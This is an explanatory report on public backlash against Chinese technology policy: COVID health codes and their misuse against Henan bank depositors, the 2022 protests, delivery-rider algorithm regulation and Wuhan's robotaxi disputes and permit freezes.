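Shenzhen and Hangzhou launched the first health codes in February 2020, inside WeChat and Alipay, the messaging and payment apps that most Chinese people already used. By the end of March almost every city had one. The national standards call for four kinds of data, according to Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*:

- personal details, such as name, ID number and phone number
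- the person's health that day, including temperature, symptoms and contact with infected people
- places the person had visited
- test results.

Users supplied some of the data behind China's health codes in a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Governments added train and plane tickets and location data from phone companies. It is unclear how much came from the apps' own records. *COVID-19 and Health Code* (Liang, 2020) describes a system that drew on app locations and online transactions. But TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020) reports that Alibaba and Tencent denied handing over customers' data during an outbreak in Beijing. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the health code app secretly collected people's locations and shared them with the police.

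The app then showed a colour. Green meant low risk and let a person move freely. Yellow meant medium risk and usually 7 days of quarantine, and red meant high risk and usually 14 days. Without a green code, a person could not enter a workplace, school, airport, restaurant, hotel or grocery shop, or take public transport. Staff checked each phone, stopped anyone with a yellow or red code and reported them to the disease control department. In some places people also had to scan a QR code at the entrance, which recorded the visit.

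Local governments set the risk levels and handled complaints about them. A yellow code meant 7 days of quarantine in Hangzhou but 14 in Shandong province. People could also be punished for living near a case. Tao et al. describe a housing estate where, after one resident tested positive in October 2022, everyone in the building and the classmates of the resident's two children got red codes.

Nearly 900 million people applied for a code, and they used the codes more than 60 billion times, according to the state-run China Daily. Few people objected at first, because the codes helped the economy reopen.

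### Two scores that cities dropped

On May 14, 2020, Hangzhou's party secretary, Zhou Jiangyong, urged the city to consider using its health code long-term, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou Party secretary urges city to expand use of health codes* (2020). Eight days later, the city's health commission proposed a permanent version that would score every resident from 0 to 100 on medical records, exercise, sleep, smoking and drinking. Drinking 200 millilitres of alcohol might lower a resident's score by 1.5 points, according to Pandaily's *Hangzhou Faces Backlash From Chinese Netizens Over Permanent Health Code Plan*. Companies would also get scores, and a sample image ranked one internet firm 80th out of 3,600.

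In a Weibo poll of some 6,600 users, 86 percent opposed Hangzhou's plan to make its health code permanent, according to Sixth Tone's *City's Plan for Permanent 'Health Codes' Sparks Online Backlash*. One satirical post imagined an employer rejecting an applicant whose health record made them unsuitable for overtime. The commission's director had called May and June important months for launching the code across the city. Four days after the announcement, a spokesperson said the proposal was only a concept with no concrete plan behind it, according to RADII's *Chinese City Faces Backlash Over Proposal to Make Health Tracking App Permanent*. Hangzhou seems never to have launched the permanent code.

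Other places extended their codes in milder ways. Guangzhou's code let people book online consultations and buy face masks, and Fujian province wanted its codes to cover medical treatment and buying medicine, according to *As Chinese Authorities Expand Use of Health Tracking Apps, Privacy Concerns Grow*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. These plans offered services without grading people, which is probably why people directed their anger at Hangzhou.

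In September 2020 Suzhou, a city of 10 million, added a "civility code" to the app that held its health code. Each person started with 1,000 points, lost some for traffic violations and gained some for volunteering. High scorers could get cheaper bus rides and film tickets. A city official said a low score would have no effect on anyone, but the police department's WeChat account had suggested the score could serve as a reference for future warnings or punishment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system* (2020). People online called the scheme "suffocating", and the city ended the trial after three days.

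Officials said they were still developing the code and that joining would be voluntary, according to Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on 'Civility Code' for Monitoring Residents*. An editorial in the state-run China Daily, *Vanity app goes against modern governance* (2020), described the code's "quick demise" and attributed the scheme to local officials who wanted to impress their superiors.

Neither city gave up much, since Hangzhou had only a proposal and Suzhou had 5,000 registered users in one district. Critics could also cite a March 2020 rule from the Cyberspace Administration that organisations should use data collected for disease control only for that purpose. Both scores count as cancelled on the scale of outcomes.

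### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022 four small banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest outside the banking regulator's office. In June many of them found that their health codes had turned red, although they had not been near an infection.

Investigators counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Of these, 446 had already arrived and scanned a code at a venue. The other 871 were outside the province, and their codes turned red when they scanned Zhengzhou's QR code from home.

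Feng Xianbin, who ran a department of Zhengzhou's epidemic command centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng was also a senior official in the party commission that supervises the city's police and courts. One of the three people who carried out the order headed a stability maintenance department, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Officials responsible for preventing protests had found that they could use a disease-control app to do so without sending police.

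The story made national news, and within days the city's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation. On June 22 they announced that Feng had lost his party and government posts. They demoted Zhang and gave demerits to the other three officials. They did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers.

In early July, after Zhengzhou officials had been punished for misusing the health codes, nine depositors from different provinces told Sixth Tone that their codes had turned red again (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). One of them said that about 400 people had been planning to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. The city blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade, which is hard to believe because the fault affected so many of the same people. The punishments had not taken away officials' ability to misuse the system.

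### The protests of November 2022

Health codes were part of China's zero-COVID policy, which aimed to stamp out every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. Local officials had strong reasons to enforce it too strictly. By May 2022 the authorities had dismissed, demoted or otherwise disciplined more than 4,000 of them over outbreaks, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023). When the central government relaxed some rules that November, no top leader publicly announced a change of policy, and cities with rising cases went back to lockdowns.

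On November 24 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people by the official count and 44 according to the Uyghur Times. Many people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the residents. Officials denied this and blamed the victims' weak "self-rescue skills". Crowds marched in Urumqi the next day, and over the weekend people held vigils and protests in at least 39 cities. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. The South China Morning Post reported that marchers in Beijing chanted "no more health code". In Shanghai, some protesters called for Xi to step down.

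| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 22 | The party congress that gives Xi a third term ends. |
| November 10–11 | The leadership approves the "Twenty Measures", which shorten quarantine and narrow lockdowns. |
| November 22 | The government's pandemic task force vows to keep zero-COVID. |
| November 24 | The Urumqi fire |
| November 25–28 | Protests spread across the country. |
| November 30 | Vice-Premier Sun Chunlan speaks of a "new situation" in fighting the pandemic. |
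| December 7 | The "Ten Measures" end most controls, including most health-code checks. |

### Why zero-COVID ended

The timing leaves it unclear how much the protests contributed to the end of the policy. The Diplomat's *Decoding China's COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2023) points out that the government had begun to relax controls two weeks before the protests, and concludes that the protests at most amplified an existing trend. But the task force was still defending the policy as late as November 22, two weeks before it ended.

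Zero-COVID was already failing to contain Omicron, a highly contagious variant, before the blank-paper protests began. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyzed official case counts from October 28 to November 11, when testing was still compulsory and the counts were fairly reliable. Infections were doubling about every 4.7 days, and each infected person passed the virus to about 1.6 others. Controls have to push that number below 1 to end an outbreak.

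Lockdowns were also hurting the economy. Economists at the investment bank Nomura estimated that areas producing more than a fifth of China's GDP were under lockdown in November, over twice the share in October. Zheng (2023) reports in *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid* that leaders from Shanghai and Guangdong urged the party to rethink the policy.

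In *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei puts most weight on local budgets. He cites a Bank of China analysis showing that local governments took in 7.4 trillion yuan and spent 14.4 trillion from January to August 2022. Such a gap is normal in China, where Beijing collects a large share of revenue and local governments do most of the spending, but it was widening. Pei attributes 229 billion yuan of extra health spending that year to zero-COVID. That is less than 1 percent of the 26 trillion yuan the whole government spent, so this spending alone cannot have emptied local budgets. Lost tax revenue and a nearly 27 percent drop in the category of income that includes land sales probably did more damage, and the land slump came largely from the property crisis.

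These pressures explain why the policy had to end, but not why it ended in the first week of December. An unnamed health official told Zheng that an earlier plan would have started reopening after the annual legislative session in March 2023 and finished by September. Pei thinks that Xi made the decision at an emergency meeting on November 27, the second day of the largest protests. No official source has confirmed the meeting, and the evidence is indirect. On that day a front-page commentary in the *People's Daily* promised to maintain zero-COVID "unswervingly", and the next day a commentary under the same pen name did not mention the policy.

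The protests most likely turned a gradual exit, planned for the spring, into a sudden one in winter. Pei and Thornton reach much the same conclusion. Xi also had one less reason to keep the restrictions after the party congress, because he no longer needed to avoid an outbreak before securing his third term.

The rapid reopening was deadly. Only 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that at least 90 percent of the population caught the virus in December, and that this would have killed 1.3 to 2.6 million people. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals. Pei argues that local officials had not dared to stock up on fever medicine or add hospital beds before the congress because it would have looked like disloyalty to zero-COVID. The protesters are therefore not to blame for the lack of preparation. With infections doubling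 every few days, a slow exit might have failed anyway.

### What survived in China

The December 7 notice ended health-code checks except in places such as hospitals, nursing homes and schools, according to Pekingnology's *Latest policy massively relaxes COVID restrictions*. Six days later the government switched off the separate "itinerary code", which tracked people's travel through phone masts. *China's Three Telecom Giants to Delete Users' Mobile Travel Data* (Zhang, 2022) reports that the three state-owned phone companies promised to delete its data. In 2023 the city of Wuxi deleted a billion records and shut 40 pandemic apps, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*.

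Elsewhere, it was less clear whether governments deleted the data. China's privacy law requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it, but a 2021 document from China's cabinet allowed governments to destroy the health codes or have them "properly handled", according to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. Caixin's *Wave of Respiratory Infections Sparks Rumors of Covid Health Codes Return* (2023) reported that people could still open Chengdu's code a year after the checks ended. Social media users claimed that Guangdong and Sichuan had brought the codes back into use. The claims were unconfirmed, and censors deleted a news report that looked into them, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete news report probing return of COVID tracking* (2023).

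China's central government launched a national platform for government services in 2019, before the pandemic, and the 2020 standards for health codes were meant to help connect local databases to it. *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022) reports that the platform also gives access to diploma, marriage and birth records. In 2022 Beijing's city government planned to link health codes to public transport. Lao Dongyan, the law professor who had opposed face scanners on the subway, warned on Weibo that officials could then easily track where people went. Weibo removed the post within 24 hours.

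The police also kept the power to find people through their phones. After the November protests, they used mobile location data to identify people who had been there and called them in for questioning. Some were still in detention months later. Compulsory health codes count as cancelled on the scale of outcomes, but the surveillance of protesters continued.

### Russia's QR-code bills

Russia had no national health code system in autumn 2021, but many regional governors required people to show a QR code, as proof of vaccination or recent recovery, to enter restaurants, shopping centres and theatres. That November the government sent two bills to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, that would have set national rules until June 2022, one for public places and the other for planes and long-distance trains. Fewer than half of Russians were fully vaccinated, so the bills could have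 shut out tens of millions of people.

The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, invited comments on the messaging app Telegram and received hundreds of thousands, many of them hostile. People protested in several cities, and the Communist Party opposed the bills. In mid-December the Duma's leaders dropped the transport bill. Deputies approved the other bill in its first reading a few days later, but the government and the ruling party shelved it in January 2022. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova said that officials had drafted it for the earlier Delta variant and that Omicron had created too much uncertainty.

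Omicron gave the Russian government, like China's, a medical reason to retreat, which makes the effect of public anger hard to isolate. But Omicron was still rare in Russia when the transport bill was dropped, so opposition is the better explanation for that decision. Dropping a bill was also much easier than abandoning zero-COVID, which Xi Jinping had defended for nearly three years. The Russian governors' own QR-code rules did not depend on the bills, and many stayed in force until the Omicron wave receded in early 2022.

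## Delivery workers and platform algorithms

Unlike the people who marched in November 2022 for an end to health codes, few food delivery riders wanted the technology they complained about shut down. The apps put them in danger but also gave them their income, so their complaints were about how the apps worked. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published an investigation into the apps' treatment of riders. Less than sixteen months later, China adopted one of the world's first regulations on recommendation algorithms, which includes an article protecting people whose work an algorithm assigns.

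### How the apps set deadlines

In 2020, Meituan and the Alibaba-backed Ele.me controlled about 98 percent of China's food delivery market. The roughly 6 million riders were mostly young men from the countryside on electric scooters. Chuang (2020), a left-wing collective that writes about China, translated *Renwu*'s account of how the system worked.

When a customer places an order, software looks for a nearby rider with a direct route and usually gives that rider three to five orders at once. A rider with five orders has ten stops, and there are 113,400 possible sequences in which every meal is collected before it is delivered. The software chooses a sequence, gives directions and sets a deadline for each order.

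A former Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. That time also had to cover slow kitchens and queues for lifts, so riders made up lost minutes on the road. One rider in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve his daily deliveries. The app sometimes gave dangerous directions, and a rider in Guizhou province had a screenshot of a route that went against the traffic for nearly two kilometres.

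Shorter delivery deadlines attracted customers, and tighter routes cut costs. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that a better algorithm let four riders do the work of five. The software also learned from riders' data, so riders who sped to meet deadlines may have helped to shorten later ones.

Riders were fined for missing deadlines. A freelance rider who was even a minute late lost half the delivery fee. Riders attached to a delivery station had fixed shifts and a minimum wage, but too many late orders could lower the station's rating and reduce the pay of everyone there, including the supervisor. In bad weather, when orders surged, supervisors could override the software's limit of 12 orders per rider and assign as many as 26. One rider in Hunan worked through a storm until two in the morning, then found that his pay for the month was lower than usual because so many orders had been late.

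*Renwu* quoted police figures from several cities, including Chengdu, where traffic police reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties involving delivery riders in 2018. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had spent years interviewing riders, thought shrinking deadlines were the main cause of the rise in accidents. Riders' accounts support this view, but the police figures can't confirm it, because the number of riders was also growing quickly.

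### The reaction to the investigation

*Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" on September 8, 2020, after six months of reporting. The original link drew 3.16 million views on Weibo alone. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that tracked labour disputes, had already recorded ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, while delivery deadlines kept getting shorter.

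Both companies responded the next day, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’*. Ele.me promised a button that would let customers give the rider five or ten more minutes, and said it would not punish riders with good records for being late. Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer. Many people complained that Ele.me was shifting its responsibility to customers. Riders were paid per delivery, and one Weibo user predicted that they would use any extra minutes to take more orders, a problem that neither promise addressed.

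State media joined the criticism. The television anchor Bai Yansong called on the companies to treat riders as "people, rather than machines", and the state broadcaster's finance channel called for more oversight, according to Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. They think the article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing internet companies. By autumn 2020 officials were turning against the companies. Regulators soon stopped the stock market listing of Ant Financial, an Alibaba affiliate, and later fined Meituan $530 million for breaking competition law. The timing helped riders a great deal, because criticising the platforms now suited the government.

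The scandal continued in January 2021, when an Ele.me rider set himself on fire because the company had withheld 5,000 yuan of his pay. In April, a Beijing labour official delivered food for 12 hours as part of a television programme and earned 41 yuan (about $6), according to Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021).

### The 2022 rules

In July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and to use a "moderate algorithm" instead. They also told platforms to ensure riders earned at least the minimum wage. A month later the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The final version took effect on March 1, 2022.

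The *Renwu* article led to only part of the regulation. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the regulator had been working on recommendation algorithms for years, mainly because news apps such as Toutiao were weakening the party's control over what people read. The passage on workers has little to do with that concern, and advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that it was included because of the article and the public outcry. This is unusually direct evidence that backlash changed a policy. For the end of zero-COVID, by comparison, outsiders have to rely mostly on the timing of events.

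Article 20 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), requires companies that dispatch work to protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays. Companies must also "establish and perfect" the algorithms that allocate orders and determine pay, working time and rewards. The article sets no minimum delivery time or maximum working day.

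Article 20 is also harder to enforce than other parts of the rules. The rules allow a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for a company that does not let users switch off personalised recommendations, but they set no penalty for violating Article 20, so officials have to find one in another law.

The companies still made changes. The rules require many platforms to register their algorithms with the regulator, and Meituan states in its public entry that it calculates four delivery times for each order and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. But in November 2021, four months after the agencies asked for a "moderate algorithm", a rider told AFP that his deadline still included the restaurant's cooking time. "If there are delays, riders take the blame," he said (Seow and Zhang 2021).

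### The end of late fines

Regulators returned to the problem in November 2024 with a three-month campaign against abusive algorithms, including those that exploit delivery workers. Companies had to inspect their own systems by the end of December, and officials then checked the results, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024).

The platforms made their clearest concession in 2025. By October, Ele.me was testing a system that deducted points instead of money from late riders, and Meituan had promised to end late fines by the end of the year, China Daily reported. A rider in Changsha told iChongqing, a local news site, that he could now earn back what he lost if he delivered the next order on time.

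In December 2025 the market regulator issued a national standard for delivery platforms. It recommends that they allow for weather, road conditions and buildings without lifts, and assume riders travel at no more than 15 kilometres per hour instead of 25. That adds almost five minutes to the time allowed for a three-kilometre trip. The standard is voluntary, but the big platforms said they would follow it.

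A month later the Cyberspace Administration published a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices that platforms should avoid. In May 2026 it announced that platforms had largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries. It also admitted that some were correcting only selected problems or were reluctant to act before their competitors did, according to China Daily's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). A company that gives its riders more time may lose customers to a faster rival, which is a good argument for rules that bind every platform at once.

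In 2020, riders told *Renwu* that they ran red lights to deliver on time. The platforms began pausing delivery countdowns at red lights only in the summer of 2026, with pilots in Suzhou, parts of Beijing and a few other cities. Meituan uses live traffic-light data and the rider's location to add the waiting time to the deadline. It expects the system to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026).

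### The 2026 rules on gig work

In April 2026 the party and the central government issued guidance on people who work through online platforms. Under the guidance, platforms should consult trade unions and worker representatives when they change how they assign orders, set pay or estimate delivery times. Platforms must also agree limits on working hours and stop sending orders to anyone who reaches the limit, The Next Web reported. The limits will be hard to enforce if they apply to each app separately, because many riders work for more than one.

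On October 8 the labour ministry published draft rules that would go further, and accepted comments until November 8. Platforms would have to sign contracts with full-time workers who meet the legal definition of an employee, and written agreements with more flexible workers. Platforms would have 48 hours to respond to a worker who challenges a pay decision or an account ban, and a person would have to review any ban, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). Unlike Article 20, the draft specifies deadlines and procedures that a rider could cite in a dispute. Analysts quoted in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) warn that financial pressures and weak enforcement could limit its effect.

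The government also has reason to be careful with the platforms because they employ people with few other options. Meituan alone registered 336,000 new riders during the early months of the pandemic, the largest group of whom were former factory workers. China now has more than 10 million delivery riders.

### What changed for riders

Injured riders have probably gained the most. Ordinary work-injury insurance generally requires a formal job, which most riders do not have. A scheme that began as a pilot in 2022 and went nationwide in July 2026 covers injuries on any platform order at no cost to riders. It had 34.59 million members by the end of that month, including drivers and other platform workers, according to *From algorithms to social protection* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. A 24-year-old rider in Ningxia who spent nearly half a year recovering from a crash learned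 that he was entitled to about 28,000 yuan.

The evidence on accidents is weaker. A Shanghai traffic police officer told City News Service, a local outlet, that rider accidents and violations had fallen since a platform changed its algorithm, but the report gives no figures. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (September 2026) still described riders who might speed or run red lights because of the countdown. The platforms could show whether the roads have become safer by publishing their detailed data on speeds, deadlines and crashes.

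It is also unclear whether riders earn more. Ending fines helps them, but a rider named Li told *China Daily* that the software now assigns him six or seven orders per trip, compared with up to 12 before. Although he welcomed the change, smaller batches could mean lower pay or longer days unless the fee per order rises. Pay was already falling before the reforms as more people joined the trade. One freelance rider told *Renwu* that he had made about 10,000 yuan a month before 2017 and later struggled to reach 7,000.

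On the scale of outcomes, delivery algorithms count as redesigned, with compensation for injured riders. The companies changed their existing algorithms, and regulators left them free to develop better ones.

### Riders who organised

The state was much less tolerant of riders who tried to improve their conditions themselves. Chen Guojiang, a rider in Beijing known online as Mengzhu ("leader of the alliance"), ran a network of 16 WeChat groups with 14,000 members and had already been detained for 26 days over a strike. In early 2021 he posted a video accusing Ele.me of cheating riders out of a Lunar New Year bonus. According to Global Voices, the video showed the app no longer assigning orders to riders close to their target.

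Police detained Chen on February 25, 2021. China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery worker activist accused of "picking quarrels"* (2021) reported that he did not see a lawyer for nearly a month. The authorities accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge they often use against activists and that carries up to five years in prison. Two fellow riders also stayed in detention, and state security officers harassed some of his supporters, according to the campaign page *Support Chinese Delivery Worker Organizer Mengzhu* (2021).

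Chen was still in custody that July, when the seven agencies told platforms to relax their deadlines. The authorities apparently released him in January 2022, weeks before Article 20 took effect, but the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022), a US government body, found no report of the circumstances. Sheehan and Du describe a long-standing official method in which police arrest organisers while regulators deal with the cause of the anger. Officials in Dongyang similarly combined concession and punishment in 2005.

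The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* reports that state media reprinted *Renwu*'s article, while censors quickly suppressed news of strikes. This matches the pattern King and colleagues found in their experiments.

The 2026 guidance lets riders' representatives comment on the algorithms, but the only legal unions are those under the party-controlled All-China Federation of Trade Unions. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) argues that the new protections will mean little unless workers can organise and hold the platforms and the government to account. The slow pace of reform supports this argument, since the platforms took more than five years after the *Renwu* article to largely end late fines.

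## Robotaxis in Wuhan

Unlike delivery riders, who depend on the apps they complain about, taxi drivers have nothing to gain from self-driving cars. In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan, a city of more than 11 million people in central China, were competing with hundreds of robotaxis that charged a fraction of the usual fare. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a unit of the Chinese search company Baidu. Public anger about them apparently led regulators to hold up new permits for several months. Regulators froze permits again in 2026, this time after Baidu's cars broke down in the middle of the road.

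### The fight over ride-hailing

Chinese taxi drivers had fought ride-hailing before robotaxis arrived. In the mid-2010s, companies such as Didi and Uber let car owners without a taxi licence pick up passengers through a phone app. Hundreds of cab drivers went on strike in cities across the country, according to The Nation's *Cabbies Are Driving the Opposition to China's Ridesharing Revolution*. In 2016 the central government legalised ride-hailing but required permits for the company, the car and the driver. Cities could add conditions, and Beijing and Shanghai accepted only drivers with local household registration.

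The permits let officials limit the number of cars but did not protect cab drivers for long. China had more than 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers in May 2024, twice as many as in July 2021, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. Some cities had begun turning newcomers away, including Guiyang in the southwest, which stopped issuing ride-hailing licences for half a year. Wuhan's authorities warned in May that the trade was becoming oversaturated.

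### Baidu's fleet

Wuhan is a centre of the car industry, and its officials wanted it to lead in self-driving cars too. In 2022 they let Baidu run taxis without a safety driver. By mid-2024 the service covered 3,000 square kilometres, more than a third of the city's land area, according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2024).

Online posts claimed that Wuhan had 1,000 robotaxis, while the city's transport bureau said 400 and CNN (2024) reported 500, with plans to reach 1,000 by the end of the year. The city had about 17,000 ordinary cabs, so a fleet of 400 to 500 robotaxis was 2 to 3 percent of that size.

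The fares caused more alarm than the number of cars. Zhang and Zhou (2024) report in *Baidu's Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges* that they paid 5.1 yuan for a 12-kilometre trip that cost 29 yuan in a regular taxi. Baidu told CNN that such prices were temporary. Deng Haibing, a Wuhan cab driver, told AFP that the companies would drive people like him out of business and then raise their fares. Other residents complained that the cars caused traffic jams by driving slowly and stopping without warning. They called the cars "silly radishes", a joke on the service's Chinese name, which means "Radish Run".

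### The letter and the collision

In late June 2024 a local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation, appealed in a letter for lower taxes and tighter limits on both robotaxis and ride-hailing cars. It claimed that falling income had forced it to take four of its 159 cars off the road since April. CNBC could not verify the letter. Sheehan notes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that more of the letter is about ride-hailing apps than robotaxis. People online mostly focused on the lines about robotaxis, including the charge that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese phrase for taking away someone's living.

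On Sunday, July 7, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* reports that Baidu called the collision mild and said the pedestrian had been jaywalking. CNN cited a *People's Daily* report that the car had run a red light. The pedestrian was not seriously hurt, but video of the collision spread within hours. By Wednesday, Apollo Go was one of the ten most popular hashtags on Weibo, and another social media hashtag was about whether driverless cars were stealing people's "rice bowls" (livelihoods).

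Online opinion was divided, and many people liked the cheap rides. Investors seem to have liked the publicity, since Baidu's shares had their largest daily gain in over a year that same Wednesday.

Local officials tried to reassure the public. The transport bureau corrected the fleet figure and described the taxi trade as "relatively stable". A month earlier, the Hubei provincial government had told a worried commenter on social media that self-driving cars could not replace drivers in the short term.

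### What the robotaxis cost drivers

Local authorities said that ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan averaged 13.2 orders a day, while a robotaxi completed up to 20. Even if all 500 robotaxis had completed 20 orders a day, their total of 10,000 would have equaled the work of only about 760 ride-hailing drivers. In addition to its ride-hailing drivers, the city had an estimated 24,000 cab drivers, according to *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), a Bloomberg report in Fortune. Robotaxis therefore cannot explain most of the drivers' lost income. The doubling of ride-hailing drivers nationwide explains the loss much better, and some of the drivers Bloomberg interviewed were not worried about robotaxis at all.

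Drivers still had reason to fear the next few years. Baidu estimated that its newest robotaxi cost 200,000 yuan to build, 60 percent less than the previous model, and many people had already turned to ride-hailing after losing other jobs.

### Did the drivers strike?

Accounts differ on what the drivers did. The Economist's *(Robots) serve the people* (2026) reports that they organised strikes and protests in 2024, and that city officials responded by telling Baidu to stop publicising its robotaxi figures. It gives no exact dates, numbers or source for either claim. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service, but this may refer to the taxi company's letter.

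Sheehan heard another version, in which drivers repeatedly booked robotaxis and cancelled at the last minute until the system stopped working. He searched for any record of this and found none.

The letter, the collision, the online argument and the city's public replies are well documented, but the strike is not. CNN, CNBC, Sixth Tone and Bloomberg covered the dispute in July and August 2024 without mentioning a strike, although a Bloomberg reporter was in Wuhan talking to drivers. Censors may have removed the evidence, as they often do with posts about collective action. Drivers could also have joined a campaign of cancelled bookings from their phones, which would leave fewer traces than a crowd. A large street strike therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller protest or a cancellation campaign remains possible.

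The order to stop publicising figures is plausible because it would have kept the subject out of the news without any downside for the city. If officials gave it, it probably applied only to Wuhan, since Baidu still publishes totals for the whole service.

### The 2024 permit freeze

In August 2024 economists told Reuters that the government might slow the rollout of robotaxis because ride-hailing provided last-resort jobs in a weak economy, according to Khaleej Times. Regulators froze approvals in late 2024 to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. Scanlon describes a freeze on new Baidu vehicles and on the company's expansion into more cities.

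The effects also reached other companies. *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (Zhai, 2025) describes a "cooling-off" period of nearly half a year, in which policymaking in Beijing and Guangzhou slowed and plans for driverless shuttle routes slipped. The slowdown started at different times in different places. Shanghai's Pudong district issued licences, including one to Baidu, in the same week as the Weibo row, and around the end of July Hengqin, an island in the south, opened all its public roads to testing.

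The cooling-off period ended with new laws. On December 30, 2024, Wuhan's legislature announced that the province had approved a city ordinance to promote self-driving cars, and Beijing's legislature passed its own the next day. Both took effect in spring 2025.

No regulator seems to have publicly announced or explained this freeze, so the link to public anger rests on accounts by journalists and researchers. The timing supports their accounts, since the slowdown closely followed the row and Baidu had not yet had a technical failure comparable to the one in 2026. On the scale of outcomes, the robotaxis count as delayed.

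### Did Wuhan change officials' minds?

Sheehan makes the larger claim that the row changed how Chinese officials think about AI and employment. He occasionally asks about a dozen people who advise the government and companies on AI to rank seven risks. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation.

Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific, and two years of poor job prospects could have changed the ranking even without the row in Wuhan. His better evidence is that several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him, independently and at different times, that the row had made officials take both job losses and the public's fear of them seriously. He finds this reaction out of proportion to a short-lived argument online, which is partly why he gives some credence to the story about a strike.

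The people he spoke to were looking back, and they may remember Wuhan because it is the easiest example of a worry that had several causes. China's first national measures on AI and employment came only in the second half of 2025, a year after the Wuhan dispute. The dispute probably gave officials an early and vivid example, while the weak job market caused much of the remaining worry.

### The outage of March 2026

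At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 had stopped, some on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. The police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure.

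According to a commentary on the Chinese news portal ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. Neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed this. A transport official in Wuhan said in April that the authorities would publish their findings, but by September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to the Chinese finance site FintecDaily.

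Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage. Later in April, Bloomberg reported that three agencies, including the industry ministry, had told cities with self-driving projects to review the projects' safety, and that China had stopped issuing new permits. Companies could not add cars, start tests or move into new cities, though Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, kept their existing services running. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*.

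| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 31 | More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stall in Wuhan. |
| April 1 | Baidu stops taking bookings in the city. |
| April | Regulators stop issuing new permits nationwide. |
| Late June | The safety review of the industry ends. |
| July | Some cities start issuing permits again. |
| Early August | Baidu takes bookings in three Wuhan districts. |
| October | XPeng wins approval to run robotaxis across Guangzhou. |

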